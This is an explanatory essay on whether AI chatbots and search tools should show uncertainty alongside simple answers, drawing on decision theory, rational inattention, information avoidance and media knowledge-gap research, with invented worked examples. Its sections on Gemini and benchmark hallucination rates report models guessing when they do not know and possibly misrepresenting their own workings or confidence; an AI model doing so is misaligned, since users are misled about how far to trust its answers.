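# Offering a simple answer and its uncertainty together: who chooses what, and who ends up misinformed

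## What is offered, and who needs the uncertainty

Chatbots and AI search engines answer questions in fluent prose, and some of the answers are wrong. The company behind the system can tell readers how likely an answer is to be wrong, leave that out, or give the plain answer first and the uncertainty only to those who ask. The last option spares people from reading more than they want, but those who would benefit most from the extra information may be the ones who never ask for it. Researchers who study news media, medical risk and weather forecasts worked on versions of this problem well before it came up with chatbots.

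Someone on tablets for high blood pressure has a headache and types "Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets?" into a search engine. A post on BMJ's blog site uses this question to describe how Google has gone from returning a list of links to showing a confident AI-generated box at the top of the page. Suppose the box reads "Yes, an occasional dose is fine for most people", with a small link under it, "How sure is this?" (The wording and the link are invented.) A user who opens the link reads that the answer is about 85% likely to be right for a person asking this, and that the main doubt is over which tablets they take, because ibuprofen can weaken the effect of some and strain the kidneys in combination with others.

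The sentence in the box is a *point answer*, a single answer or number with no statement of how likely it is to be wrong. The link leads to *uncertainty detail*, information on how likely an answer is to be wrong or how far off it may be. This can be a probability, a range, a set of alternatives or a stated doubt. The *format* is how the uncertainty is expressed. "85%", "right for 17 people in 20" and a bar filled to 85% of its length are three formats for the same uncertainty, and "probably" is a less precise fourth. *Layered disclosure* means showing a short version first and putting the detail behind a click, a tap or a further question. The *default* is what a user sees without doing anything, here the "yes" alone.

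*Openers* are people who would open the detail, and *non-openers* are people who would not. People sort themselves into these groups by choosing whether to see the information. This *self-selection* makes the evidence hard to interpret, because openers may differ from non-openers in many other ways. Two differences come up often in the research. *Numeracy* is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Researchers measure it with a test or by asking people to rate themselves, and the two measures can disagree. *Need for cognition* is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking.

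The 85% is useful only if the system has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Of all the answers it gives at 85%, about 85 in 100 should be right. *Overreliance* is accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong, for instance by taking the ibuprofen with the one kind of tablet that rules it out. *Misinformed* is used more broadly than usual, to describe anyone who is surer than the evidence warrants or who decides differently than they would have after seeing the uncertainty detail. So a user who reads a correct "yes" and takes the ibuprofen without harm has still been misinformed if they would have asked a pharmacist first had they seen the 15% chance of error.

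### Four ways to offer more than one format

An interface can show the answer and the uncertainty side by side on one screen. At the end of 2026, some products do something similar, but they show whole answers from different models rather than one answer with a probability attached. Model Council, a mode in Microsoft Copilot's research agent, Researcher, runs one question through a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic. It keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes alone. The AI search company Perplexity has a feature of the same name that sends a query to several models at once, according to the trade outlet CIOL. Perplexity advises users in its help text to "move forward with confidence" where the models converge and to dig deeper where they disagree.

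This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but agreement is not a calibrated probability. Models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake, and a second opinion then makes the user more confident in it.

Neither Model Council is on by default. Microsoft's requires a Copilot license, an administrator who has allowed Anthropic's models, and membership of an early-access program, and the user must still pick it from a menu before typing the question. Perplexity's comes with a $200-a-month plan or the top business plan. The people who see two models disagree have therefore selected themselves before any answer appears, by seeking out the feature and usually paying for it.

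*Layered disclosure* is the arrangement in the ibuprofen example, and Google has used it for real medical questions. The company says its AI Overviews, the boxes above the search results, will "inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a Guardian investigation from early 2026, accused it of playing the warnings down. According to the text carried by the Irish Examiner, users first saw medical advice with no disclaimer. They had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the additional advice to find a notice, in smaller, lighter type, that the text was "for informational purposes only". Even after a click and a scroll, users got about the least detailed statement of uncertainty possible, a general notice that didn't help them tell a shaky answer from a solid one.

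Google has also built a richer second layer, a "Double-check" feature in its Gemini chatbot, which it was advertising in 2025 as a way to verify a response using Google Search. According to Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of interface examples, Gemini ran a search when the user clicked the button and compared its own statements with what it found. It then colored them green or orange or left them plain, depending on how similar they were to other content on the web. A pop-up explained the colors, which only users who pressed the button saw. Similarity to other web pages is an imperfect measure of accuracy, but the colors at least showed which statements were in doubt.

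With a *user setting*, the person chooses once, for example to always or never show a percentage, and the system applies that choice to every later answer. Microsoft's model menu is a little similar, because the user chooses before asking the question. But a setting also applies to questions the user had not thought of when choosing it. Someone who turned percentages off because they cluttered recipes will not see one with an answer about ibuprofen either.

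The last way is *on request in conversation*, which every chatbot offers because it takes follow-up questions. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* tells users that they can keep chatting to get simpler language or more detail. They can also ask "how sure are you?", but nothing prompts them to, whereas a link at least reminds the reader that there is something to know. The reply is also more generated text. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can present inaccurate information as factual, and that it can misrepresent how it works when people ask, for example, how it was trained. Asking how confident it is comes close to asking how it works, so that answer may be unreliable too.

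So in the Google, Microsoft and Perplexity features above, a user who does nothing gets the answer and at most a general disclaimer. The user has to click, open a menu, subscribe or ask a well-chosen question to learn anything about how reliable that particular answer is.

### Three meanings of "needing" it

It is easy to say that optional detail fails "the people who need it most". The phrase can mean at least three things.

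A person can need the uncertainty because they have a decision that the probability would change. The headache sufferer has one if they would take the tablet at a 2% chance of error but ring the pharmacist at 15%. The probability at which they would switch depends on how much trouble the call is compared with the harm it might prevent. Someone who plans to ring the pharmacist anyway has no such decision, and neither does someone who is only curious, though both may find the detail interesting.

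People may also need the uncertainty because they can't judge the answer's reliability unaided. A nurse who reads "an occasional dose is fine" will think at once of the tablets for which it isn't, but most patients have nothing to check the sentence against. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 daily users of language models in roughly this position. Each read three AI-written texts (a biography, an account of a historical event and a scientific explanation) on subjects that most people in a pilot group had recognized but did not know in detail. As they read, the participants highlighted whatever seemed doubtful and explained why. Those with partial knowledge found specific conflicts between the text and what they knew. Those without background knowledge often doubted the whole text but could not point to a particular claim. Even noticing a doubt was hard. One reader said,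 "I was not sure whether I was actually uncertain about this part."

Participants also fell back on surface cues, and both very specific and vague details made them suspicious. The group was small and young (the average age was 23), and the texts came from a small open model, Qwen3-8B, so the study is better evidence of what the difficulty is like than of how common it is. Participants wanted help that put the most important doubts first, came in layers and could be adjusted. But the researchers had asked them to look for doubts, so the study does not show whether someone with a headache would open the layers.

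Finally, needing the uncertainty can mean that the user starts out overconfident. If answers of this sort are right 85 times in 100 and the user thinks they are right 99 times, seeing the uncertainty would correct a mistake the user does not know they are making.

These can pick out different people. A pharmacist with a customer at the counter has a decision that turns on the probability but can judge the answer alone. A student copying the "yes" into a quiz can't judge it but has almost nothing at stake. A patient who distrusts everything a chatbot produces may have a real decision to make and no way to check the answer, yet not be overconfident at all. If the detail put the answer at 99%, it would show this patient that they could take the painkiller, so a patient who avoids a safe painkiller because they didn't look at the detail has also lost something.

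The kind of need a user has may affect whether they open the link. Someone with a close decision has a reason to open it, and if they know the decision is close, they may find the optional detail without any help. Overconfident users see no reason to check, so the mistake that the detail would correct also keeps them from opening it. For users who are unable to judge, the vague, general doubt that Mei and colleagues observed might send them to the link, or might leave them unsure what to look for. A finding that people who opened the link "needed" the information more, or less, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of need the researchers measured.

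### How often leading models guess

Much of this would have little practical importance if AI systems said "I don't know" whenever they didn't know. Some come fairly close, and others are a long way off. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual recall with questions from business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know, though people often misread it as the share of answers that are wrong.

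The rate varies widely between models. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, so newer models do not always have lower rates. GPT-6 Astra had been a large improvement. In September, on an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for it, against 92% for its predecessor.

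For someone reading a point answer, it is more useful to know what share of the answers a model does give are wrong, which can be estimated from the published figures. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, and half of its responses that aren't correct are wrong answers. If it answers a share c of the questions correctly, then c − 0.5(1 − c) = 0.48, so c is about 0.65. The other rows are calculated the same way.

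| Model | Guessing rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test, but when it does not know the answer, it still guesses more often than not. Because it knows more than Opus 5.5, a smaller share of its answers is wrong. About one in eight of its full answers is still wrong, and a guess given as a point answer can look just like a fact. The Gemini models are wrong much less often, but they give no full answer to between a third and a half of the questions. A refusal is also a kind of uncertainty detail, and the only kind users cannot skip.

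These figures don't show how likely the ibuprofen answer is to be correct. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for models, so its test is harder than everyday use. It also measures recall, whereas a search product looks things up before it answers. Still, the figures make it implausible that the point answers people read every day are all so reliable that the detail would add nothing.

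### Splitting the question

Whether optional detail about uncertainty fails the people who need it depends on who skips it, whether they would have gained from it, and whether showing it to everyone would work better.

These questions need separate answers. Even if hardly anyone clicks "How sure is this?", that would be harmless if the people who skip it were mostly pharmacists, students and people who were going to ring the doctor anyway. Records of clicks, including clicks on the sources under AI answers, cannot settle this, because they show who skipped but not whether skipping did them any harm. If the people who skip it are mostly overconfident patients with a decision to make, showing them the 85% could help, but only if they would read and understand it, and a person who does not care to open a link may not care to read a percentage either. Showing it to everyone could also do harm,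 by burying the answer or by frightening a wary patient off good advice.

To find out what people lose by not opening the details about uncertainty, a researcher has to show those details to people who would not have opened them, know who those people are, and compare their decisions with those of similar people who got only the simple answer. Few studies have done this with AI answers. Much of the evidence comes from settings where people chose between news and entertainment, or read a risk figure from a doctor or a chance of frost from a forecaster. How well that evidence applies to chatbots depends partly on whether those people skipped information for the same reasons chatbot users do.

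## When optional detail reaches the right people, in theory

Meteorologists worked out long ago when a probability is worth having. Suppose someone can protect themselves against an event at a cost C, and will lose L if it happens while they are unprotected. If the chance of the event is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so protection is cheaper when p × L is more than C, or p is more than C/L. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014), protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the chance is above 0.1.

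In *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, Carter (1972) credited the rule to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier. The rule also applies outside weather. In the ibuprofen example, protection is the call to the pharmacist, which is worth making when the chance of error exceeds C/L.

Under this rule, a probability is worth having only if it could change what the person does. Palmer and Richardson quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." For example, someone with a C/L of 0.1 gains nothing from learning that the chance is 70% rather than 40%, because they should protect themselves either way.

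With a point answer, somebody else has chosen the threshold. Carter assumed that a forecaster who must say yes or no picks the more likely outcome, which in effect gives every user a C/L of 0.5. A chance of 0.3 then becomes "no". That suits people whose ratio is near 0.5, but many people's ratios are much lower. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson collected estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

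Richardson also compared yes/no forecasts of rain five days ahead with probabilities for the same event. Users with a ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast from the yes/no version. Users below about 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing from it beyond what they would get from knowing how often it rains. All of these users did better with the probabilities. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, had already concluded that forecasters could make their forecasts more valuable by communicating them better, without becoming more skilled at forecasting.

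The rule holds only if people can put a number on the harm and care only about their average outcome over many decisions. Carter pointed out that someone with little capital, who can't afford a run of losses, will sensibly protect more often. A patient at risk of kidney damage is in a similar position, since they have only one pair of kidneys. The probabilities also have to be calibrated, or even users who choose the right threshold will apply it to an inaccurate probability.

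### A thousand users and one "no"

In this invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether some bad event will happen to them. Each faces a 0.3 chance, and the point answer is "no". For 200 of them, protection costs 10 and the unprotected event costs 100, so their C/L is 0.1. The other 800 have a C/L of 0.6. They wouldn't protect themselves even if they knew the chance was 0.3, so they lose nothing by seeing only the "no".

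The 200 should protect themselves. If they trust the "no", each has an expected loss of 30. Protection would have cost 10, so 20 of that loss is avoidable. If nobody opens the detail, the avoidable loss across all 200 is 4,000.

Now suppose 300 people, or 30%, open it, and all of them understand it and act on it. The avoidable loss depends on who they are. If they include all 200, the loss is zero. If opening is unrelated to need, 30% of the 200 open it, which leaves 140 unprotected and a loss of 2,800. If only 20 of the 200 open it, the loss is 3,600.

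So the opening rate alone isn't enough to work out the loss. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which 10 to 28% of people clicked the source links an AI system gave them. In the example, if 28% of people opened the detail, the loss could be zero or the full 4,000. If 10% did, there would be some loss, but we can tell only because we know that 200 people need the detail, and 100 openers can't include them all.

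Who needs the detail also changes from one question to the next. Suppose the same 1,000 people ask about something with a chance of 0.55, so the point answer is "yes". The 200 now choose correctly without opening the detail, but the 800 choose wrongly. If their protection costs 60 and their loss would be 100, they pay 60 to avoid an expected loss of 55. They waste 5 each, again 4,000 in total.

### Deciding whether to look

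In the simplest model, a person opens the optional detail when the expected benefit exceeds the effort of clicking, reading and understanding it. The expected benefit is what they would save if the detail changed their decision, multiplied by how likely they think it is to do so.

Suppose one of the 200 believes that a "no" from this chatbot usually means a 2% chance, but means 30% one time in ten. Opening the link would save this person 20 in the 30% case, so the expected benefit is 2, and the person will open it if they value the effort at less than 2. Someone who thinks "no" means 30% only one time in a hundred has an expected benefit of 0.2 and probably won't open it. The 800 would act the same way at any chance below 50%. If they know their own stakes and know that "no" means less likely than not, they correctly leave the link closed.

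Economists have a general theory of this, *rational inattention*, in which people choose how much to learn by weighing better decisions against the mental effort of getting there. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review it. One of their examples is a manager who must set a price without knowing market conditions exactly. In a simple version, where the ideal price moves one for one with conditions, the best level of attention on a scale from 0 to 1 is

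1 − λ / (2rσ²),

or zero if that comes out negative. Here λ is the cost of attention, r is how expensive mistakes are, and σ² (a variance) is how uncertain the manager is before looking. With λ and r both at 1, a manager with an uncertainty of 2 pays attention at a level of 0.75. At an uncertainty of 0.5 or less, the manager does not look at all. The σ² in the formula is how unsure the manager feels, which need not be how unsure the manager ought to be.

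People do seem to behave somewhat like this. The best parallel to a link under an AI answer is a field experiment by Bartoš and colleagues (2016), which Maćkowiak and colleagues describe. The experimenters answered job and apartment ads by email under fictitious names that suggested different ethnic groups. Each email had a link to a résumé or a personal website, and they recorded who opened it. The clicks fitted two predictions of the theory. Employers who turn most people down should look less closely at applicants from a negatively stereotyped group, because the résumé is unlikely to change a rejection. Landlords who accept most applicants should look *more* closely at the same group, because those are the applicants they might turn away.

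Other studies in the review found similar results. Managers in New Zealand knew more about the state of the economy when they expected to change their prices soon. In a survey experiment, people who learned that a recession would put their own jobs at greater risk became keener to see an expert forecast of the chance of a recession. These findings suggest that people who know what is at stake for them will ask for the probability.

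### The case for leaving it to the user

Richardson objects to arbitrary thresholds because nobody can choose a suitable one without knowing the user's cost-loss ratio. This is a good argument for giving people probabilities, and an equally good one for letting them decide whether to look at them. Someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen knows whether they are a pharmacist, a student with a quiz or a patient who will ring the doctor regardless of the answer, but the company behind the chatbot can't tell.

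Detail that people don't want also takes effort to read. Maćkowiak and colleagues count the effort of paying attention as part of people's welfare, alongside the results of their decisions. They cite research on health insurance in which offering customers fewer plans could leave them better off. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) applies the same theory to AI systems that show a set of possible answers instead of one, and notes that a person can rationally choose a less informative signal because it takes less effort to process. On this view, someone who reads only the "no" may have made a good choice.

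The example of 1,000 users shows how strong the argument is once it includes the effort of reading. The first column gives the avoidable loss, and the other two add the reading effort for everyone who sees the detail.

| Who sees the detail | Avoidable loss | Total if reading costs 1 | Total if reading costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 300 people, including all 200 who need it | 0 | 300 | 1,500 |
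| 300 people, regardless of need | 2,800 | 3,100 | 4,300 |
| 300 people, including 20 who need it | 3,600 | 3,900 | 5,100 |
| Everyone | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

If the right people open the detail, letting people choose is best at either level of reading effort. When that effort counts as 5, half as much as the protection, it would even be better to hide the detail from everyone than to show it to everyone. But if opening is unrelated to need, showing it to everyone is better than offering a choice as long as the effort counts as less than 4. For a short line such as "30% chance", 4 looks high, at least for someone comfortable with percentages. So the argument for choice depends much more on how closely opening the detail matches the need for it than on how much people dislike reading.

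In theory, people can choose sensibly whether to seek more detail and still make worse decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models AI advice that arrives before a person decides how much to find out for themselves. The advice can lower the payoff from the final decision because the person then investigates less.

In another invented group of 1,000 people, 80 will suffer an event that costs 100 unless they spend 10 on protection. Checking costs 3 and shows for certain whether a person is one of the 80. Without AI, checking is worthwhile for everyone, so the group spends 3,000 on checking and the 80 spend 800 on protection. With AI, 900 people are told "no" and 100 are told "yes". Of the 900, 27 will still suffer the event, but a 3% risk is too low to make checking worth 3. None of the 900 check, and the 27 lose 2,700 in total. The other 100 still check, for 300, and the 53 of them who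 are at risk pay 530 for protection. The total cost falls from 3,800 to 3,530, so the group is better off on average, but 27 people suffer harm they would have avoided without the AI.

An economist who counts effort as a downside can defend this outcome. The defense is weaker if the 900 didn't know that "no" meant a 3% chance, because they never knowingly agreed to the trade.

### When the answer hides the reason to look

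In the model, people decide whether to open the detail based on what they *believe* it might contain, and the point answer helps form that belief. Anyone among the 200 who takes the "no" as certain will mistakenly calculate an expected benefit of zero, as the 800 will correctly. None of these people will open the link, so they will all look the same in a record of clicks.

Maćkowiak and colleagues acknowledge that the theory allows for people who start out with wrong beliefs, and that these beliefs can do more damage than in other models because they also misdirect attention. In their hiring example, an employer who is confident enough about an applicant in advance accepts or rejects without looking. Similarly, employers in the résumé experiment who expect little from a group open fewer of its links, so they can miss strong applicants who would have changed their minds. An overconfident chatbot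 user can likewise skip the detail that would have corrected them.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that how much attention people paid to an AI system's explanation depended on how surprising it was. If people treat details about uncertainty the same way, they will give the least scrutiny to wrong answers that match what they already think, which are also the ones they are least likely to catch unaided.

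Chatbot users may not learn from experience when to read the detail. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the theory to fit repeated decisions best, such as those of a personnel manager who reads hundreds of résumés a day and knows where to look, and to fit new, quick, one-time decisions less well. People ask chatbots a lot of questions, but most are probably about things like recipes and spelling, where skipping the detail does no harm. A habit formed on those questions could easily carry over to the one about ibuprofen. And people who never find out that an answer was wrong can't learn that they should have read the detail.

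Most models of rational inattention also assume that people have precise beliefs about how likely each possibility is. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) instead studies a decision maker who does not fully trust their own beliefs. This more realistically describes someone who has no idea how often a chatbot's "no" is wrong.

Effort can keep optional detail from reaching the right people even when they judge its benefit correctly. Suppose two of the 200 each expect a benefit of 2, but one reads percentages easily and puts the effort at 1, while the other finds them hard and puts it at 3. Only the first opens the link, though both have the same amount to lose. Showing the second person the figure directly saves the click but doesn't make the percentage easier to understand. In one survey experiment that Maćkowiak and colleagues cite, people with low numeracy changed their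 beliefs less when given information.

### Not wanting to know

People also avoid information because they are afraid of it. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) reserve "active" avoidance for people who know the information is available and would decline it even if getting it took no money or effort. This excludes people who never noticed the link under an AI answer and people who skipped it to save effort.

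People sometimes avoid information that could be useful to them. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, participants could be tested for two types of herpes virus. Five percent gave up a $10 payment to avoid learning their result for the first type, and 16% did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious. Investors check their portfolios less often when the market is down, and those with large holdings are more likely to avoid looking. Golman and colleagues note that the people who could benefit most from feedback are often the most likely to avoid it.

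A note about how sure a chatbot is will rarely be as frightening as a test result, and for a recipe it isn't frightening at all. It may be for questions about health or money, and then users' willingness to open it probably depends on whether the answer was good or bad news. The uncertainty detail can only take away some of the comfort of "that lump is almost certainly harmless", but it offers hope after an alarming answer. An experiment by Eil and Rao fits this pattern. People received early hints about how they had done on an IQ test or how attractive others found them, and those whose hints were disappointing were less likely to ask for the full result. So worried users may open the detail after bad news and leave it closed after good news, although false reassurance can be more dangerous than a false alarm.

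On the other hand, people are more likely to want information they can act on. Yaniv, Benador and Sagi asked people whether they would take a genetic test for a disease. Between 33 and 47% said yes if there was no treatment, and between 80 and 93% if there was one. This is encouraging because the 200 users in the example can protect themselves easily, so they have little reason to avoid the detail. But they have to know that the protection exists, which they can't learn from a bare "no".

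Avoiding information isn't always a mistake. Golman and colleagues argue that people's feelings about their beliefs are a legitimate part of their welfare, and that investors who don't check their portfolios during a crash may avoid selling in a panic. Avoidance is more worrying when people then act as if the feared possibility did not exist. Golman and colleagues cite a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Those who had not taken the test knew they might carry the disease, but they made the same sorts of life decisions as people whose tests had shown that they did not.

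## Media studies of what people learn when they can choose

Most people who skip the news do so because they prefer something else, not because they are afraid of it. Media researchers were studying what these people miss long before the internet.

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970), in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, proposed the *knowledge gap hypothesis*: when the media cover a topic more, people of higher social status learn about it faster than others, so the knowledge gap between the two groups grows. They measured status by education, and expected less educated people to gain knowledge too, but more slowly. They limited the hypothesis to science and public affairs news of general interest, leaving out subjects like sports and gardening.

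They gave several reasons to expect a gap. Educated people tend to read more easily, know more about the topic already and talk to more people who might bring it up. They also choose more news of this kind, and at the time most of it appeared in print, which publishers aimed at educated readers. An earlier campaign to teach adults in Cincinnati about the United Nations had largely fit this pattern. The people it reached were mostly better educated, younger and male, and the researchers who studied it concluded that they needed it least.

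Some of the other evidence is striking but inconclusive. In 1949, under 20% of college-educated Americans expected people to reach the moon in the foreseeable future. By 1965 over 80% did, compared with only 38% of those with a grade-school education. During a 1959 newspaper strike, college-educated residents of the affected town got an average of 0.44 more questions right on an 11-question news quiz than residents with a high school education. In a nearby town that still had its paper, the difference was 1.08. But the towns differed in other ways, and nobody had tested the residents before the strike.

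In a third study, interviewers in Minneapolis and St. Paul gave people science articles and asked them what the articles said, so nobody had to seek the articles out. Even then, more educated people tended to understand the articles better, and this link was somewhat stronger for topics that local papers had covered heavily.

This account mixes ability with interest, and the difference matters for a link under an AI answer. If people don't open the link because they can't follow percentages, the company could try a simpler format, but a simpler format behind the same link won't help people who don't care to look.

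### Prior's news fans and entertainment fans

Prior (2005), in *News vs. Entertainment*, argued that lack of interest had become the main obstacle to learning about politics. In the 1960s and 1970s, Americans tended to decide to watch television first and then pick the least objectionable program. In one study from the early 1970s, 40% of people reported watching programs because the channel was already on or because someone else wanted to see them. The networks all showed news around dinnertime, so people with little interest in politics watched it anyway and learned something. Cable and the internet let them choose something else, and gave people who like news much more of it. If that is right, average knowledge can stay flat while the gap between the two groups widens.

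To test this, Prior needed to know what people liked, as opposed to what happened to be on. The survey listed ten television genres, including sitcoms, sports, soap operas and news, and asked people to rank their four favorites, then mark any others they really disliked. The score ran from 0 for people who ranked news first to 5 for people who disliked it. Only 5% ranked news first and 3% disliked it. Exactly half neither ranked it nor marked it as disliked.

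The survey company interviewed 2,358 randomly selected US residents in early 2002 and 1,650 of them again in April 2003. Prior used people's preferences and media access in 2002 to predict their political knowledge in 2003, controlling for what they had known in 2002. This makes it harder to argue that well-informed news fans had simply been the first to buy cable.

How much people liked news made little difference to their knowledge if they had neither cable nor home internet access. Among people with both, those who liked news best knew about 27% more than those who disliked it, or about two more correct answers on a 15-item test, going by Prior's coefficients. The difference between the most and least educated was about 9%.

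Voting followed a similar pattern. Among people who disliked news or were indifferent to it, the probability of voting was about 0.64 for those with cable and internet access and 0.69 for those without. Among people who ranked news in their top three, it was about 0.82 with access and 0.65 without. Respondents reported their own voting, and cable was not randomly assigned, so other differences between subscribers and non-subscribers could explain part of the gap. Prior also repeated the analysis on older surveys that had only rough measures of preference. In those surveys, a strong preference for entertainment was associated with 20% less knowledge among cable viewers, but internet access did not widen the knowledge gap.

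Prior concluded that "motivation, not ability, is the main obstacle" to an evenly informed public. The dinnertime news worked like a default, informing people who would never have asked for it, because avoiding it took more effort than watching. Prior stopped short of wanting to bring those days back, and quoted the economist Anthony Downs, who thought that if people were forced to acquire information, the loss of freedom would probably outweigh the gain. That is a serious objection to taking away people's channels, but a much weaker one to printing "about 85% likely to be right" next to an answer, because people can still ignore it.

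### Eighteen democracies

If choice by itself widens the gap in political knowledge, it should have grown in every rich country that went online. Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen (2021), in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, tested this in 18 established democracies between 1996 and 2015, when internet use there rose from 7% of people to more than 80%.

In their main test, the researchers asked people to place their country's largest parties on an 11-point scale from left to right, and scored each person by how close the answers came to experts' placements. For each country and election, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists normally use for incomes. A coefficient of 0 means everyone knows the same amount, and 1 means one person has all the knowledge. The researchers repeated the analysis with factual questions about politics.

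In most countries, inequality in knowledge stayed about the same over time and didn't rise with internet use or broadband access. It fell in France and Germany, where the least knowledgeable fifth of people improved. Education still strongly predicted knowledge, but no more strongly than before. In Norway, where the researchers also had data on political interest, the knowledge gap between interested and uninterested people did not grow between 1997 and 2017.

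The United States was a partial exception. Inequality in knowledge started high there and rose, mostly because the least knowledgeable fifth came to know less, as Prior would have predicted. But on the factual questions, the gap between more and less educated Americans did not grow. Haugsgjerd and colleagues note that Americans are less used to thinking of parties as left or right, and that growing hostility between the parties may have led people to place them too far apart.

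The researchers found no support for the idea that public broadcasting explains the difference between the US and other countries by showing news to people who wouldn't seek it out. They suggest other reasons why choice may matter less than Prior thought. People cope with having many options by sticking to a few familiar outlets, which are often the same ones others use. Friends and social media feeds expose people to news they weren't looking for. And people who watch more entertainment may not watch less news, if they spend more time on both.

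The two studies also measured different things. Prior compared people who liked news with people who didn't, and tested them largely on current events and officeholders. Haugsgjerd and colleagues had no measure of media preferences or use, relied on education everywhere except Norway, and mainly tested knowledge of party positions, which change slowly and which people may have learned years earlier. A gap between news fans and entertainment fans could have grown without showing up in their results. The Norwegian data make this less likely, but Norway is only one country. It seems safest to treat Prior's finding as evidence about American media around 2000, not as a general law about media choice. Political scientists are still studying the question, and *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries* (Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that growing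 media choice casts doubt on how much people learn from the news.

### Experiments with a group that chooses

Surveys can show that people who skip the news know less, but not how much they would have learned from it. An ordinary experiment, which randomly assigns some people to read an article and others not to, measures the average effect on everybody. That average combines the effect on people who would have chosen to read the article with the effect on people who never would. The psychologist Carl Hovland pointed out in 1959 that experiments fully expose their audiences to a message, while in ordinary life the audience is mostly people who chose to see or hear it.

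Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, proposed adding a third group whose members choose their own treatment. Medical researchers had already used similar designs in trials where patients have strong preferences between treatments. The same design would work for an AI interface. One group would get only the point answer, the second would get the answer with the uncertainty detail shown, and the third would get the answer with a link to the detail. Most experiments with AI answers leave out the third group.

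Let P be the average accuracy of people's decisions when everyone gets the point answer, D the average when everyone gets the detail, and F the average when people choose. A share s of the free-choice group opens the link. Because the researchers assign people to groups at random, about the same share of every group should be people who would open the link if they had one.

Write Pₒ and Dₒ for the accuracy of openers with the point answer and with the detail, and Pₙ and Dₙ for the accuracy of non-openers. Then:

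P = s·Pₒ + (1 − s)·Pₙ

D = s·Dₒ + (1 − s)·Dₙ

F = s·Dₒ + (1 − s)·Pₙ

The last line differs because, under free choice, only openers see the detail. Subtracting the first line from the last removes the non-openers and leaves F − P = s(Dₒ − Pₒ). Subtracting the last line from the second removes the openers and leaves D − F = (1 − s)(Dₙ − Pₙ). So:

gain for openers = (F − P) / s

gain for non-openers = (D − F) / (1 − s)

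In an invented experiment, P is 0.50, D is 0.62, F is 0.56 and 30% of people open the link. Openers gain 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20, and non-openers would have gained 0.06 / 0.70, or about 0.09. Each non-opener misses less than half of what an opener gains, but there are more than twice as many non-openers, so together they miss as much as the openers gain. Per 1,000 people, the link produces 60 extra correct decisions, and showing the detail to everyone would produce 60 more.

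A company that only looked at its own usage records could easily get this wrong. Suppose that in the free-choice group, openers are right 77% of the time and non-openers 47%. The full picture is then:

| | With the point answer | With the detail | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openers (30%) | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Non-openers (70%) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

The records would show only the 0.77 and the 0.47. A reader could conclude from them that the detail improves accuracy by 30 points, but a third of that difference exists because openers were more accurate to begin with.

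### What the estimate depends on

The calculation assumes that choosing does not change the effect. People who open the detail must get as much from it when it appears automatically as when they click to see it, and people who don't open it must do as well with an unopened link on the screen as with no link. Leeper (2016) states this assumption in *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?*

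It could easily fail for AI answers. People may read more carefully when they have asked to see something, and a link labeled "How sure is this?" is a hint that the answer might be wrong. If the hint alone raised non-openers' accuracy by 2 points, F would include 1.4 points that had nothing to do with the detail. The correct gains would then be about 0.15 for openers and 0.11 for non-openers, much closer to equal. Researchers could check for this with a fourth group that sees a link it can't open, though that might annoy people.

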